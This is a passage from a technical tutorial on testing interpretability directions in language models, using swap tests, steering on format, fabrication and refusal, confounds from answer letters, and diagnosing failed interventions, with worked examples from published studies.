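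The control should match the removal in energy as well as rank, as it should when copying components between runs. If removing the direction has no effect, the tester should repeat the removal at every later layer, since those layers may rebuild the signal from the rest of the activation.

### Swapping the coordinate

Fabien, a researcher then at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, used swaps to test gender directions in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. One pair of inputs was "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If a direction contains everything the model uses about gender at that layer, swapping the coordinate should give one sentence the other's predictions. For the probability $p$ of a word such as "pink", success is

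$$\frac{\log p_{\text{swapped}} - \log p_A}{\log p_B - \log p_A}.$$

If the probability is 0.0001 for A and 0.01 for B, a swap that raises A's probability to 0.001 is 50 per cent successful. Fabien clips the result to between 0 and 1, but unclipped values are more informative because they show when a swap moves the output the wrong way.

Ordinary probe directions failed this test, doing almost as badly as the difference between the model's output weights for "she" and "he". Fabien then used gradient descent to find the direction whose swaps worked best on simple English sentences, and it also worked on harder sentences and on French ones. But in a later note, Fabien reports that the method did much worse on web text with the pronouns and names exchanged, and that removing the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on benchmarks. A direction optimised to pass a swap test therefore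 needs to be tested on a held-out source, as a probe does.

Swaps also need sentence pairs that differ only in the property being tested. If the sentences differ in other ways that affect the output, even a perfect direction will score below 100 per cent. A direction that carries several concepts at once can also wrongly pass, so Fabien tested the gender direction on pairs about politics and on true and false facts.

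### Perfect detection without control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and colleagues studied two behaviours in Gemma 2 2B; control failed for one but worked for the other, output format. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. The team made a direction by subtracting the output weights for the first of these marks from those for an opening brace. Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks every time and left every answer correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect, nor did any of 10 directions made from unrelated pairs of tokens.

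The same direction also detected the format, but a difference-of-means direction fitted on activations with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to it. The fitted direction may therefore not be the one that steers a behaviour, even when that behaviour is easy to steer.

The difference-of-means direction detected invented entities perfectly, but intervening with it made the model fabricate more. A second direction, built by hand from the output weights, contrasted cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". It also separated real from invented entities almost perfectly. Adding it cut fabrication from about 70 to 40 per cent on 100 questions, and the model refused none of 50 questions about real entities. The two directions' AUROCs couldn't have shown which one would reduce fabrication.

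A refusal direction, also built from output weights, had a cosine of 0.12 with the hand-made detection direction. The values for four models lay between 0.12 and 0.20, which Galeone and colleagues interpret as a small but consistent alignment. A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. Both directions favour "I" and oppose "The", while "It" appears on opposite sides. If the output weights of different words were otherwise unrelated, these shared words alone would give a cosine of

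$$\frac{(1 + 1 - 1)/(5 \times 4)}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} = 0.11,$$

because the lists contain five words on each side for detection and four for refusal. The team used the same lists for every model, so similar values across models don't rule this out. The overlap doesn't weaken their main point that the two directions are far from parallel. They also warn that this cosine doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

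To combine detection and control, they rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on 115 new questions.

| Questions | Without intervention | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented entities, refused | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible invented facts, refused | 13% | 60% |
| Real entities, wrongly refused | 0 of 55 | 1 of 55 |

The damage check is encouraging, but the sample is small: one false refusal in 55 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent. It is also unclear whether the rotation helped. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the model refused 17 times with the unrotated direction and 18 times with the rotated one. The larger test didn't include the unrotated direction.

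The refusal direction had an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector of invented entities. Successful steering and good detection are therefore not evidence of each other.

### Steering the concept or the answer letter

A direction fitted on multiple-choice answers may steer the model towards a letter instead of a concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. They fitted directions with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters on held-out questions without changing the directions.

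Suppose a direction is meant to move answers from "taboo" to "expected", and the letters are reassigned so that A means "expected" instead of C. A direction that tracks the concept should now favour A, while one that tracks the letter should still favour C. The table gives the change in the difference between the log-probabilities of target and source, minus the effect of random directions of the same length. The values are averages over four models and three pairs of labels.

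| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as fitted) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Testing only with the original letters would have shown a large effect without revealing the problem. The published values also allow a rough estimate of how much the letters and labels each contributed. If the direction adds a fixed amount to the score of each letter and each label, averaging a column over all six assignments cancels the contribution that the column doesn't measure. The averages are 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for labels. Their sum of 4.6 agrees with the 4.63 in the first row, so nearly four fifths of the original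 effect probably came from the letters.

The effect also depended on where the activations came from. Directions fitted to activations from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, had almost no effect on the answer letters. On a probability scale, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of each direction that affects the letters. They calculated how small changes to an activation affect the letters' logits, and used this to define a subspace of at most 16 dimensions. The component inside this subspace had 15.4 per cent of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of its effect on the letters, while the rest of the direction kept 1.0 per cent.

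This is not very surprising, because the subspace consists of the directions to which the letter logits are most sensitive. In the linear example, the component of $v$ along $r$ keeps the whole effect by definition, however short it is. The 15.4 per cent figure is more informative. A random direction would have less than half a per cent of its squared length in 16 of several thousand dimensions, so the fitted directions did contain a substantial letter component. The result also means that the share of a direction's squared length in a subspace can be a poor guide to how much of its effect comes from that subspace.

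Letters don't always have the larger effect. The labels affected the Qwen model more when the team also varied the order of the options and their symbols. On a dataset that asks whether actions are bad, ok or good, the label effect was larger for all five reassignments. A tester who uses multiple-choice questions should therefore reassign the letters every time.

If the claim is about what the model writes, the test should also measure the direction's effect on free text. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for three behaviours in two Llama 2 models and had language models score the free-text answers from 0 to 10. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers, but its effect on free text was −0.13 (95 per cent interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy direction lowered the multiple-choice measure by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points.

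### Why the effect varies between examples

In the linear example, adding $\alpha v$ changes every logit difference by the same amount, but real models respond much less evenly. Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, using difference-of-means directions from 250 pairs. Steering had the intended effect on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of held-out questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

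If the effects were normally distributed and a third of them were negative, their standard deviation would be more than twice their average. The average effect alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the next input. Braun's thesis reports average effects of 2.12 to 3.15 on the six most steerable datasets, where 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of questions moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and some directions had a negative average effect.

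Steering is more reliable when the difference vectors used for fitting agree, meaning that they have high cosines with their mean. The thesis also divides the average length of the differences by the length of their mean. This ratio was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all differences are equally long, the ratio is one divided by their average cosine with the mean, so the average cosine would be about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

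Datasets whose two classes were better separated along the direction also tended to be more steerable. But Fisher's linear classifier separated the classes completely even on less steerable datasets. It was evaluated on the same activations it was fitted to, and a linear boundary can almost always separate 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

The agreement measure is useful for comparing behaviours but not for comparing prompt formats. Braun tried seven formats, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions made the difference vectors agree more, probably because every pair contained the same contrast between instructions, but they didn't make steering more reliable. Directions from different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

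Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. The training and test questions also use fixed answer tokens, so some of the effects may be on the answer letters rather than on behaviour. A tester can still use the agreement as an easy-to-compute warning before running an intervention, if the compared behaviours share one prompt format.

### What a failed intervention shows

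A swap along $v$ may fail because the layer or token position is wrong. To check this, the tester can swap the entire activation between two examples instead of only its coordinate along $v$. Galeone and colleagues copied whole activations from runs with clean JSON into runs with the code marks at layers 20 to 25, and the marks disappeared in all ten trials. If the whole swap has no effect, no direction at that layer and position is likely to pass a swap test. If the whole swap works but the swap along $v$ doesn't, the layer is suitable but $v$ misses whatever matters there.

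A dose that is too small may hide a direction's effect. The format direction changed nothing below a dose of 2.5 and removed the code marks every time above 3.5, so a tester who stopped at 2 would have wrongly concluded that it had no effect. Too large a dose can also hide an effect, because the behaviour can't be judged once the output is meaningless.

The model may also store the property in several places. Suppose it refuses a request whenever either of two separate signals is high, and harmful requests raise both. Removing one signal changes nothing because the other still triggers refusal, but adding either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse. So if adding a direction changes the behaviour but projecting it out does not, redundancy is a plausible explanation. To test for redundancy, the tester can remove the direction, fit another on the remaining activations, and repeat,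 while checking that removing the same number of placebo directions leaves the behaviour intact.

If swapping the whole activation works but intervening on the direction still fails at every reasonable strength, both alone and together with the refitted directions, the direction probably tracks a correlate of the property. For invented entities, that correlate seems to have been prompt structure.

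A direction can still work as a detector when intervening on it fails, because detection only requires reading the score. The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* detected falsehoods across domains even though steering with the general direction was slightly harmful. A direction that merely correlates with the property can detect it as long as the correlation holds, and finding out how widely it holds requires scoring examples from new sources.
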